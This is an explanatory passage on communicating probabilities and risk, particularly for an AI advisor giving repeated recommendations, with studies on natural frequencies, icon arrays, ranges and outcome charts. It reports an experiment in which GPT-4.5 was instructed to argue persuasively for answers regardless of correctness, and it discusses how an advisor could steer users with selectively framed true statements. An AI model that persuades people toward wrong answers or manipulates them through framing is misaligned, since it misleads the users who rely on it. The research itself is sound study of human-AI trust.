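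Even explanations designed to correct such errors can contain one. On the day before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher and colleagues asked 1,592 Americans for the chance that at least one of ten people at a dinner table had COVID-19. They then showed some of them a step-by-step explanation that went from a 4% infection rate to a 40% risk for the table, which is ten times 4%. If infections are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%, and it is lower if members of a household tend to be infected together.

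### How errors change reliance on an AI advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a run of errors by an AI system. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. Participants saw the correct answer after each of these conversations.

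In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant about a question they had been unsure of. After four correct answers, 95% of participants switched to the model's answer, compared with 80% after two correct and two wrong answers. Even after four wrong answers, 61% switched, although only about 40% would have done so by chance.

Suppose a participant starts out 99% sure that the advisor is right nine times in ten, and allows a 1% chance that it only guesses. A guesser is 625 times as likely to make four errors in a row, so by Bayes' rule the 1% should rise to 86%. A participant who has no idea of the answer loses no accuracy by following a guesser, which may explain part of the 61%. On the fourth question, about which participants had felt confident, only 35% of those who had seen nothing but errors adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs. But across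 the three groups, the conversations also raised average confidence on the final question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Participants got better at resisting the bad advisor only when they saw the correct answers after each conversation. When Jones and colleagues left the answers out, the bad advisor persuaded participants 48% of the time and the good one 38%. Reliance began high and fell only when people saw errors. In a later experiment, participants trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

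People also react to an AI system's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants initially took an AI system that reported 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and many revised this estimate over 50 rounds. A user who hears "60%" from a new advisor may similarly expect more than 60%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference between correct and incorrect advice was even smaller, at about a seventh of a point.

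*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI system's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. In the paper's own study, 210 people judged whether an AI system had placed the right puzzle piece. Those who saw only its usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements, compared with 36% when the system described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the wrong placements. Doubts based on the model's own estimates were poorly targeted and could do more harm than good.

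An advisor that states 60% for every recommendation gives users no such help in telling good recommendations from bad ones, so they can learn only from the results. Jones and colleagues' participants found out immediately whether the advice had been wrong, but an investment may take months to succeed or fail, and 40% of sound recommendations from a 60% advisor fail. Even with independent results and complete records, a user would need about 150 recommendations on average before the results were 20 times as likely under a 60% success rate as under a 50% one.

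## Frequency formats and icon arrays

A *frequency format* states a probability as a count, such as "60 out of 100" instead of "60%". The writer has to decide what the 100 are, so a count tends to specify the reference class, which a bare percentage leaves open. Counts can also make it easier to combine several probabilities, an effect that many of the best-known experiments have tested.

### One test result in percentages and in counts

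The usual example is a medical test, such as the breast-cancer screening at age 40 in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). One per cent of the women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

With percentages, the solution takes three steps:

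1. Women who have cancer and test positive make up 1% × 80% = 0.8% of all women screened.
2. Women who test positive without having cancer make up 99% × 9.6% = 9.5%.
3. The chance of cancer after a positive test is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5), or 7.8%.

*Natural frequencies* are counts made by dividing one group into smaller subgroups. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Readers don't have to multiply by the 1% prevalence, because the count of 8 already reflects that only 10 in 1,000 women have cancer.

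Counts lose this advantage if each one is out of a different group. Suppose a doctor says that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of every 1,000 without it. A patient who compares 800 with 96 will put her chance of cancer at 89%, because the two equal groups don't reflect how rare cancer is. Doctors make errors of this size too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a study in which 95 of 100 physicians gave an answer between 70% and 80% to a similar question.

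### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written reasoning showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Some versions simplified the calculation by giving how many women test positive and how many both test positive and have cancer. On these, the students solved 28% with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

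A second experiment, with 15 students, tested whether naming the group is enough to help people solve the problems. Students gave 60 correct solutions to problems that began "1% of women" and 66 to problems that gave one woman's probability. An advisor that replaces "60%" with "60% of my recommendations" therefore makes its claim clearer, but not easier to combine with other figures.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a partly evolutionary explanation for why frequency formats help. They argue that for most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, as a doctor without books might remember how many patients with a symptom turned out to have a disease. Other researchers argue that any wording helps if it makes clear that one group is part of another. This structure seems to matter more than counting people, since dividing 1,000 "chances" into 10 and 990 also keeps the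 calculation simple.

The average benefit of natural frequencies across many studies is smaller than in the original experiment. McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 studies with 9,611 participants in a 2017 meta-analysis, reprinted in Jacobs's 2021 thesis, *On the Significance of Information*. They estimate that in the simplest kind of study, 4% of people solve Bayesian problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. A visual aid adds 22 or 23 percentage points in either format. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports a similar gain from tree diagrams, which raised correct answers from 6% to 22% with percentages and from 42% to 60% with natural frequencies.

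Three quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems with natural frequencies, even in the simplest design. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many participants translated the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. People may also not notice which format helps them more. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of participants interpreted the results correctly from counts and almost nobody did from percentages, but ratings of the information's usefulness did not differ significantly between formats.

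An AI advisor can avoid much of this difficulty by doing the calculation and stating the answer. Trevena and colleagues note that some suggest doing this for patients. For example, "Of 103 women with a positive test, 8 have cancer" requires no arithmetic from the reader. The counts behind the answer are still worth including because they show why it is so low.

### When evidence arrives in stages

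Natural frequencies become awkward when a second test follows the first. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) compared them with *odds*, the ratio of people with a condition to people without it. The 329 participants, who were medical and psychology students, used both formats in random order to interpret a virus test with the same figures as the mammogram.

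Before any test, the odds of infection are 10 to 990. A positive result is about eight times as likely in an infected person as in an uninfected one, so the odds after one positive test become 80 to 990. If a second, independent test is also positive, the odds become 640 to 990, a 39% chance of infection. With natural frequencies, the student has to turn "8 of 10" and "95 of 990" back into 80% and 9.6%, then apply these to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who tested positive. About 15 people test positive twice, and about 6 of them are infected.

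| Problem | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Odds did better for two tests, although nearly nine in ten students still got the answer wrong. The students also found odds harder to understand, and those who had met such problems before did no better with odds on the second test. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports better results for counts. Medical students averaged 45% correct with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities over four tasks, some with two or three pieces of evidence. Schulz and colleagues point out that earlier studies of repeated tests supplied the counts for the combined results, which may explain much of the difference.

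Someone judging an advisor by its results also receives evidence in stages. The user in the earlier example sees a 10% chance that the advisor is right only 40% of the time instead of 60%. This user can picture 1,000 advisors, of which 100 are the worse kind. Five failures in a row happen to about 8 of these 100 and about 9 of the other 900, so about 8 of these 17 advisors are the worse kind. This is close to the exact figure of 46% and easier to follow than Bayes' rule. If a sixth recommendation fails, the user has to take 60% of the 8 and 40% of the 9. With odds, the user only multiplies the odds of 7.6 to 9 by 1.5 again to get 11.4 to 9, which is a 56% chance that the advisor is the worse kind.

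### Counts and icon arrays for a single probability

Most advice doesn't require the user to combine probabilities, and the case for counts is much weaker when there is only one figure to understand. The fullest evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a review of experiments published up to 2020 on how to present health numbers to the public. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 findings from 316 papers on probabilities alone and concludes that no single format is best for every purpose.

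*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how well people read off, remember, compare and calculate with single probabilities. Studies conflict on whether percentages or counts are easier to read off and remember. People may remember a figure better with fewer decimal places. There is weak evidence that people compare chances better when they share a denominator, as in "10 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000", than when they are written as "1 in 100 and 1 in 250", where the larger number stands for the smaller chance. An advisor could easily create this problem when it describes losing streaks. In a series of 100 recommendations, the chance of six failures in a row is about 1 in 5 and the chance of eight is about 1 in 28. With a common denominator, these are about 21 in 100 and 4 in 100.

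The "1 in X" format also makes a chance seem larger. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), Ancker and colleagues found this effect in 16 of 22 comparisons and rated the evidence as strong. The 60% advisor's user has a 1.7% chance of an overall loss after 100 recommendations, and "1 in 60" would probably worry them more than "17 in 1,000". There is strong evidence that people judge a chance to be equally large whether they see it as a percentage or as a count out of a number such as 100. Trevena and colleagues had warned in 2013 that the count might seem larger, especially to people less comfortable with numbers.

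In *Beyond Fracture Probability*, Nguyen (2026) goes further than this evidence allows, arguing that calculators of bone-fracture risk should replace their single percentage with statements such as "18 out of 100 women like you" and that people consistently understand these better than percentages. Nguyen calls these statements natural frequencies, but they are simple counts, and the strong results for natural frequencies come from problems that require combining probabilities. The better argument for the change is that the count specifies a group and a period.

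An *icon array* shows a count as a picture, usually a grid of 100 symbols with the affected cases in colour. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people remember the number better when the symbols are human figures instead of blocks. Including the unaffected cases matters much more. Four coloured figures alone make a chance look larger than the same four shown with 96 white ones. Five highly credible comparisons showed this, although five less credible ones found no difference. Adding a complete array to a count such as "4 in 100" doesn't change how large the chance seems, and may help people pick the larger of two chances. An advisor can therefore safely add a picture if it draws all 100 cases. Showing both groups may also guard against one-sided wording, since people judge success to be more likely when a message counts successes than when it counts failures.

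Far less is known about what people do after seeing these formats. Of the roughly 466 findings in Part 2, 282 concern how likely an event seems or how people feel about it, and only 67 concern behaviour or intentions. Many of the studies measured immediate reactions. Only the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and wording in terms of gains or losses had moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions. All three can also change how large an identical chance seems, which makes them poor models for honest advice. Evidence on animated and interactive graphics is also thin, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*. None of this shows whether a user who has seen a good icon array will keep to a sensible stake through a losing streak months later.

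### Counting people, decisions and series

*Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* applies icon arrays from medicine to gambling. It treats "a 40% chance of success" and success "four out of every ten times it is played" as the same information. The two are equivalent over a very long record, but a user may read the count as a forecast for the next few plays, which is usually wrong. If an advisor's recommendations succeed 60% of the time, the chance that exactly six of the next ten succeed is only 25%.

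A count of people can't replace a count of one person's decisions, because advice can work better for some users than for others. If the advice works every time for 60 of every 100 users and never for the other 40, "60 of 100 people made money" is true, but each user's next 100 recommendations will either all succeed or all fail.

The table gives three ways for the advisor to state its record or prospects, each with a different unit of counting.

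| Wording | What it counts | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Last year 100 people each followed one of my recommendations, and 60 made money." | People | Whether the same rate applies to them, and how a series would go |
| "If you follow 100 of my recommendations, expect about 60 to succeed." | The user's own decisions | How far the total could fall short, and in what order the failures would come |
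| "In 46 of 100 such series you would meet five failures in a row." | Whole series of 100 recommendations | How likely an overall loss is, and what the failures would cost |

The wording about people suits someone who will follow one recommendation and resembles the people counted. The wording about 100 decisions lets a user who stakes £100 each time work out the expected gain of £2,000. Only the wording about series prepares the user for a bad run, though it doesn't show when the failures will come. The advisor should add that five failures cost £500 at this stake. Nguyen similarly criticises fracture calculators for reporting the chance of a fracture without explaining what one would mean for a patient's survival or independence.

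If an advisor says that 46 of 100 "such series" contain the losing streak, the phrase has to mean series with a fixed 60% success rate and independent results, because clustered failures can raise the 46 to 90. The advisor should also avoid saying "46 of 100 users", because an AI system can give the same recommendations to thousands of people at once. If 100 users follow the same 100 recommendations in the same order, either all of them will have the losing streak or none will, although each had a 46% chance of it.

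Readers can also mistake a count converted from an estimate for a record of real cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that real counts show how large the sample was. An advisor that guesses at random between two equally likely results has a 38% chance of getting at least 6 of 10 right, but only a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100. An advisor with six successes in ten attempts should therefore not write "60 out of 100". A record of 1,000 past recommendations contains only ten separate series of 100, far too few to measure the chance of a streak precisely. The advisor should say that the 46 comes from a calculation.

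An icon array with 60 of 100 symbols coloured shows the expected number of successes but not the order in which successes and failures occur. Designers normally group the coloured symbols, and there is moderate evidence that this makes arrays easier to compare. But a reader who took a grouped array for a series would see 60 successes followed by 40 failures, an order that almost never occurs. To show the risk of a losing streak, each symbol should stand for a whole series, with 46 of the 100 coloured to mark those that contain the streak.

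Counting series also makes it possible to answer a question that many users will have after five failures in a row, which is whether they are now heading for an overall loss. The calculation has the same form as the mammogram problem, with the streak in place of the positive test. For a firm 60% rate and independent results, 1,000 series divide roughly as follows:

| | Overall loss | No overall loss | Total |
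|---|---|---|---|
| At least five failures in a row | 15 | 444 | 459 |
| No such streak | 2 | 539 | 541 |
| Total | 17 | 983 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the losing series contain a streak, but only 15 of the 459 series with a streak, or about 3%, end in a loss. If the success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, rather than certain to be 60%, about 480 of 1,000 series contain such a streak, and about 214 of these, or 45%, end in a loss. A user who has just been through a streak therefore also needs to know how certain the 60% estimate is.

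## Ranges, outcome tables and charts

An icon array sorts cases into two kinds, such as series with a losing streak and series without one. But a series of 100 recommendations can have any number of wins from 0 to 100. An advisor can present these possible totals as a range, a table or a chart, and people's choices depend on which one they see.

### Two kinds of range

An advisor can give a range for its probability of success or for the user's result. "My success rate is between 50% and 70%" shows how uncertain the advisor is about its own rate, while "After 100 recommendations you will most likely have gained between £700 and £3,300" shows how much luck could change the user's total.

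With a stake of £100, independent results and a firm 60% rate, 82% of series end between £700 and £3,300. About 52% end between £1,400 and £2,600, and about 95% end between £200 and £3,800. "Most likely" could describe any of these ranges, so a range needs its own probability, or the reader can't tell a cautious advisor from a bold one. Even with the 82% attached, the reader learns nothing about the other 18% of series, such as how many end in a loss, or about the path to the final result.

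The range for the result also depends on how certain the 60% estimate is. If the true rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, only 23% of series end with a gain between £700 and £3,300. To cover about the same share of series as before, the range would need to run from a loss of £800 to a gain of £4,800.

Readers can't work out their possible gains and losses from a probability range alone, because it leaves out the payoffs and the number of recommendations. The range is also ambiguous. "Between 50% and 70%" could mean that one unknown rate applies to every recommendation, or that some recommendations have a 50% chance of success and others a 70% chance. If each recommendation is independently equally likely to have either chance, the whole series behaves exactly as if every recommendation had a 60% chance. An overall loss is far more likely if one unknown rate applies to all of them.

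### How readers fill in a range

Readers also have to guess which values inside a range are likely. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory asked people in three studies how likely they thought the different values in a numerical range were. Answers varied widely, in similar ways for ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes. People who were more comfortable with numbers more often thought the middle values were the most likely. Adding a best estimate to the range made this answer more common, and adding a simple graphic made answers more alike.

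The differences matter to someone who follows advice repeatedly. The table shows the chance of an overall loss after 100 recommendations for readers who all accept that a single rate between 50% and 70% applies throughout.

| How the reader pictures the rate | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|
| It is either 50% or 70%, with equal chances | 23% |
| Every value from 50% to 70% is equally likely | 9% |
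| 60% is the likeliest value, and the chances fall steadily to zero at 50% and 70% | 5% |
| It is exactly 60% | 1.7% |

"Most likely 60%, and almost certainly between 50% and 70%" is therefore much more informative than the range alone.

### Whether a range costs the advisor trust

Advisors may avoid ranges for fear of seeming unsure. Earlier research gives them some reason to, since people tend to assume that a confident advisor knows more. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether this fear is justified in 12 experiments with 17,615 participants. In ten of them, sports fans predicted outcomes such as the total points in an upcoming American football game. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model, and in most of the experiments chose whether to submit their own number or the forecast. Accurate predictions earned a bonus.

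Half the participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while the others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People who saw the range chose the forecast about 3 percentage points more often. The difference was in this direction in nine of the ten sports experiments and was statistically significant in five. It did not depend on whether the range covered 75% or 95% of outcomes, or on whether people had seen the advisor's past results.

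The effect is small, but it is enough to reject the idea that a range puts people off. It did not depend on the quality of the advice, and some advisors in these experiments gave random forecasts, so a range may also make a bad advisor slightly more persuasive.

Van der Bles and colleagues reported similar results in 2020 for trust in facts and statistics. They found no evidence that people trusted a scientific source less when it gave a numerical range. The small losses of trust they found came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words. An advisor that replaces "I can't be certain" with "between £700 and £3,300, with 82% probability" therefore risks losing little trust. But the sports experiments used ranges for results, so they are weaker evidence about a range like "50% to 70%", which readers could take as an admission that the advisor doesn't know its own record.

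### Showing the combined result of repeated bets

A range gives only two numbers from the outcome distribution. In several experiments, researchers showed people the whole distribution and measured whether they accepted more or fewer bets.

Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, used a bet with a 50% chance of winning $2,000 and a 50% chance of losing $500, a more generous version of the bet Samuelson offered his colleague. About 45% of people accepted a single play, according to Ert and Erev (2013) in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*. About 63% accepted five plays. When people saw the distribution of totals from five plays, 83% accepted. The totals ranged from a loss of $2,500 to a gain of $10,000, with only a 3% chance of losing money.

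Anyone could have worked out the distribution from the odds, so it added no new facts. Redelmeier and Tversky also found that people tend to go back to judging a bet by itself when someone singles it out from a larger set, and that doctors choose differently when they consider cases one by one rather than as a group. An advisor that answers one question at a time encourages users to judge each decision by itself.

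These shares depend heavily on wording. Ert and Erev describe an experiment with the same amounts and odds that asked people to choose between the bet and "$0 with certainty" instead of asking whether they would play. With this wording, 78% took the single bet, an increase of 33 percentage points. That is more than the 20 points that the distribution added for five plays, although the two shares for the single bet come from different groups of people.

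Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, compared repeated bets that had nearly the same distribution of totals but different losses on each play. People still reacted to the size of the single loss. Many who turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of totals. Benartzi and Thaler also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into shares when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

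All these bets were good ones, so the experiments could not show whether seeing the distribution helps people judge bets or simply encourages them to gamble. *Is broad bracketing always better?* (Webb and Shu, 2017) tested this by adding bad bets. Webb and Shu used Benartzi and Thaler's original materials for the good bets and wrote matching ones that lost money on average. Each of 144 online participants chose between a series of bets and a guaranteed amount, which was always better than the average result of the bad series and worse than that of the good series. For some choices they read a description of a single bet and the number of plays, and for others they saw a chart of the possible totals, with one # sign for each percentage point of probability.

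| Series | Average result | Certain alternative | Chose the bets from the description | Chose the bets from the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good bets, e.g. 90 plays of a 10% chance to win $0.75 and a 90% chance to lose $0.01 | gain of $6 | gain of $3 | 34% | 72% |
| Bad bets, e.g. 60 plays of a 10% chance to win $0.25 and a 90% chance to lose $0.10 | loss of $4 | loss of $2 | 42% | 8% |
| Bets that can only lose, e.g. 50 plays of a 90% chance to lose $0.10 and a 10% chance to lose $0.50 | loss of $7 | loss of $4 | 43% | 11% |

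Based on the descriptions, participants were more willing to take the bad bets than the good ones. The chart corrected both mistakes, and did so again when Webb and Shu multiplied all the amounts by ten. They played out only good bets for real money, and only for ten participants, so the answers about losses were hypothetical. They also define the better choice as the one with the higher expected value, which is reasonable for a few dollars but not for stakes that could ruin someone.

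A second experiment, with 291 people, tested whether a picture of the number of plays would be enough. Some participants saw one block of ten dots for every play, coloured to show the chances of winning and losing, so a series of 120 bets appeared as 120 blocks. Participants accepted the good bets 53% of the time with the dots, 63% with the written description and 78% with the chart of totals. The gap between the dots and the description could easily be chance. Repeating the picture of a 60% success rate for every recommendation would therefore probably not help the advisor's user, who needs to see the results added up.

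Leaving rare totals out of the charts also affected the answers. Most of the charts omitted any total with a probability below 1%, as Benartzi and Thaler's had, so the lowest total shown for the good bets was $0. With that chart, 77% of participants chose the bets, but the share fell to 65% when Webb and Shu restored the rare totals, including some losses. For one of the good bets, 120 plays with even chances of winning $0.25 or losing $0.15, the chance of an overall loss is only about 0.2%. Omitting such rows makes a series look safe, but a tiny chance may look bigger than it is when it has its own row. The advisor's 1.7% chance of an overall loss is large enough that it should always have a row, with the figure beside it.

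### When a combined result changes little

The usual explanation for these findings is *myopic loss aversion*, the idea that people feel losses more strongly than gains and judge each bet separately, so a combined result with fewer losses appeals to them more. If this fully explained the findings, any advisor could get users to take more risk by showing them long-run results.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, tested this with real funds over a year. Each of 597 American adults divided $325 among four mutual funds, which held US shares, international shares, US bonds and short-term debt, and received whatever the holdings were worth at the end. Some saw charts of one-year returns since 1971, some saw charts of yearly returns averaged over five years, and others saw no charts. Those who saw either kind of chart put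 11 to 12 percentage points more into shares than those who saw none. The five-year charts did not increase total investment in shares compared with the one-year charts, because they raised investment in US shares, as Benartzi and Thaler had found, but lowered it in international shares.

In the same study, whether participants checked their returns every week or every six months also made no significant difference to the share of money they put in stocks. A follow-up experiment suggested why earlier studies had found a difference. Those studies typically used a bet that gains 250% with probability one third and otherwise loses the whole stake. People risked more on that bet when they saw results less often, but the effect disappeared with a milder bet that gained 25% or lost 10%, and also when people had to wait days for the result.

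A chart of averages, drawn on the scale of a single £100 stake, would also look much safer than a chart of totals. The standard deviation for the advisor's 100 recommendations is £980 for the total but only £9.80 for the average, although both figures describe the same distribution of outcomes. The advisor should therefore show the total amount that the user will gain or lose.

In Moher and Koehler's *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (2010), students received 100 cents in each round and decided how much to stake on a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. They staked more when they made three identical decisions at once than when they decided one at a time. When the chance of winning varied between 30% and 37% from bet to bet, grouping the decisions had no reliable effect, and students who made three decisions at once staked less when the three results were added up for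 them. Real recommendations also differ from one another, so an advisor shouldn't count on users to combine them correctly just because it lists them together.

Some bets are rightly less attractive when their results are combined. Langer and Weber, in *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion*, show that people can find a series more attractive when they judge its bets one at a time. Beshears and colleagues explain that this happens with bets that carry a small chance of a large loss. Suppose a recommendation has a 90% chance of gaining £30 and a 10% chance of losing £200, for an expected gain of £7. Over five such recommendations, the chance of an overall loss is 41%, because one failure outweighs four successes. Even over 100, it is 12%. "This works 90% of the time" would be an especially poor guide to such a series.

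### What a chart of final results hides

A chart of final results can therefore make bad bets look bad as well as good bets look good. Its more basic flaw is that it leaves out everything that happens before the end. With a firm 60% rate and a £100 stake, about 98% of series of 100 recommendations end level or ahead. But the user falls below the starting level at some point in about two thirds of series, and is at least £500 down at some point in about 13%, although only 0.6% of series end that far down.

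For a user with only £500, the chart is wrong as well as incomplete. In roughly 12 of every 100 series, the total falls by £500 and later recovers. The chart counts the recovered total, but this user would have run out of money before the recovery.

A chart of final results also looks almost the same for an advisor with a steady 60% success rate as for one whose rate drops from 70% to 50% halfway through, although the second is more likely to have a long losing streak.

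The advisor could instead say that 46 of 100 such series contain five failures in a row. That sentence has the opposite flaw, because the 46 doesn't depend on the payoff. If a success paid £200 instead of £100, the expected gain over 100 recommendations would be £8,000. If it paid £50, the user would lose £1,000 on average. The warning would be the same for all three series, so it can't help anyone choose among them.

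An advisor can therefore push users towards or away from the same recommendations while saying only true things. Webb and Shu found that a chart of totals raises acceptance of good bets. Drawing attention to each step can lower it. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997), the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. Beshears and colleagues' null results suggest that this effect is weaker with ordinary investments. None of these experiments tested a sentence about losing streaks, so any estimate of its effect is a guess.

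People who are shown neither, only the single bet, make the mistakes in Webb and Shu's table. An advisor can reduce the problem by showing the totals and the streaks together. This table shows both for 1,000 series with a firm 60% rate, independent results and a £100 stake. Each # stands for about 20 series.

| Final result | Chart | Number of series | Of these, with at least five failures in a row |
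|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | # | 17 | 15 |
| £0 to £800 | ###### | 114 | 86 |
| £1,000 to £1,800 | ################ | 325 | 184 |
| £2,000 to £2,800 | ################## | 364 | 137 |
| £3,000 to £3,800 | ######## | 155 | 34 |
| £4,000 or more | # | 25 | 3 |

A user can see that losing streaks happen in good series as well as bad ones. But the advisor chose to count streaks of five losses, and counting streaks of three or eight would leave a different impression.

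The user's circumstances are a better basis for that choice than the advisor's taste. Someone who can afford every possible path and won't stop early should decide from the final results. They need the streak figure mainly so that they don't abandon a good series after five failures. For someone who has only £500, or has a bill to pay halfway through, the advisor should begin with the 13% chance of being £500 down, because that loss could end the series.

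### Charts built from single outcomes

Most charts of a distribution show probability as height or area, which readers have to convert into chances. Researchers have designed several displays that show separate outcomes instead, so that readers can count them.

With a *distribution builder*, the user chooses a spread of outcomes instead of being shown one by the advisor. *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products* (Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe, 2008) describes one for retirement savings. The user arranges 100 markers on a scale of possible retirement incomes, and the program shows whether the user's savings could pay for that arrangement. A user who wants to move the worst markers up must move others down. At the end, the program reveals which marker represents the user's own result. The arrangement shows the advisor which risks the user would accept, which a stated probability can't.

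Ordinary people can use such a tool. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, showed people a stream of numbers and tested what they had learned about the frequency of each value. Some people built the distribution on screen, and the researchers calculated averages and ranges from it. These were more accurate than the averages and ranges that other people stated directly. The errors that Urminsky and others found in people's estimates of repeated events may therefore be partly due to how those researchers asked the question.

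A *quantile dotplot* divides a distribution into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. For the advisor's 100 recommendations, three dots would fall between £0 and £800, six between £1,000 and £1,800, seven between £2,000 and £2,800, and four between £3,000 and £3,800. To find the chance of gaining at least £2,000, the reader counts 11 of the 20 dots and gets 55%, close to the true 54%. None of the 20 dots shows a loss, because the chance of an overall loss is only 1.7%. A plot with 100 dots would show two losses.

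In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues had people use bus forecasts to decide when to leave for the stop. With a 50-dot plot, people's decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty, and varied less from one occasion to the next. Text describing the uncertainty worked less well, and its usefulness depended on which probability it gave. A chat advisor that gives only one range may have the same problem.

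A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one draw from a distribution. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared it with error bars, which show a range as a line, and violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape that is widest at the most likely values. People judged two or three uncertain quantities together much more accurately with the animation, for example when estimating how often one would exceed another. For most questions about one quantity, they did about equally well with all three displays.

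An animation of the user's final total would probably add little, because the total is a single quantity. Animation could help more in comparing two advisors whose results depend on the same events, since separate ranges don't show how often one would beat the other. Each frame could also show a whole path from the first recommendation to the last, including the falls and recoveries that a chart of final results leaves out.

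### What fits in a chat reply

An advisor limited to plain text can still give both kinds of range, a table of totals, and a simple chart. The best evidence that a chart improves choices about repeated bets comes from Webb and Shu, whose charts were rows of # signs that any chatbot can type. Each row needs its percentage written out, because long rows are hard to count and may wrap on a phone. A quantile dotplot also works in plain text when turned on its side, with one row of dots for each band of results.

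Plain text can't animate a hypothetical outcome plot. The advisor could type out a few sample series instead, but so few draws may misrepresent the whole distribution. A distribution builder needs a screen where the user can move the markers and immediately see what each change costs.

A chat advisor can offer a cruder version of that choice by describing the same series at two stakes. For a user with £500, cutting the stake from £100 to £50 roughly halves the expected gain over 100 recommendations but lowers the chance of ruin from 13% to 1.6%. The advisor can use the answer to gauge how much risk the user will accept, then adjust the stake and ask again.

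## Simulated experience

A chart shows a whole outcome distribution at once. *Simulated experience* instead lets the user meet outcomes one at a time, much as they would if they followed the advice. For the 60% advisor, it takes four steps:

1. **Specify the distribution.** Each recommendation gains £100 with probability 0.6 and loses £100 with probability 0.4.
2. **Draw an outcome.** The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a success if the number is below 0.6.
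3. **Show it, then draw the next.** The user sees each result as it arrives, often with a running total or a growing bar chart.
4. **Let the user repeat.** They can draw as often as they like, or change the stake and start again.

The program adds no information to the distribution from the first step, and any error in that distribution reaches the user. The argument for simulation is that people may learn more from experiencing outcomes than from reading about them.

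### Choices from description and from experience

People choose differently depending on how they learn the odds. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group reads the odds of two gambles in words. Another group sees two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and every click draws one result. In one version the clicks are free and the participant makes a single real choice at the end. In others, every click wins or loses money.

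One of the choices is between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the certain loss, although the gamble loses only slightly more on average (3.2). Most people who learn by clicking take the gamble. Readers act as if the rare loss were more likely than it is, while clickers act as if it were less likely, which psychologists call *underweighting* of rare events. Researchers infer this weighting from people's choices and compare it with the true probability, which may differ from the share of losses a participant happened to see.

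When the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, people who learned from experience made choices consistent with underweighting it 13.3 percentage points more often. Across all probabilities, the gap averaged 18.7 points when one option was safe and 7 points when both were risky. An advisor warning of a rare disaster therefore can't treat words and simulated draws as interchangeable, because they tend to push people in opposite directions.

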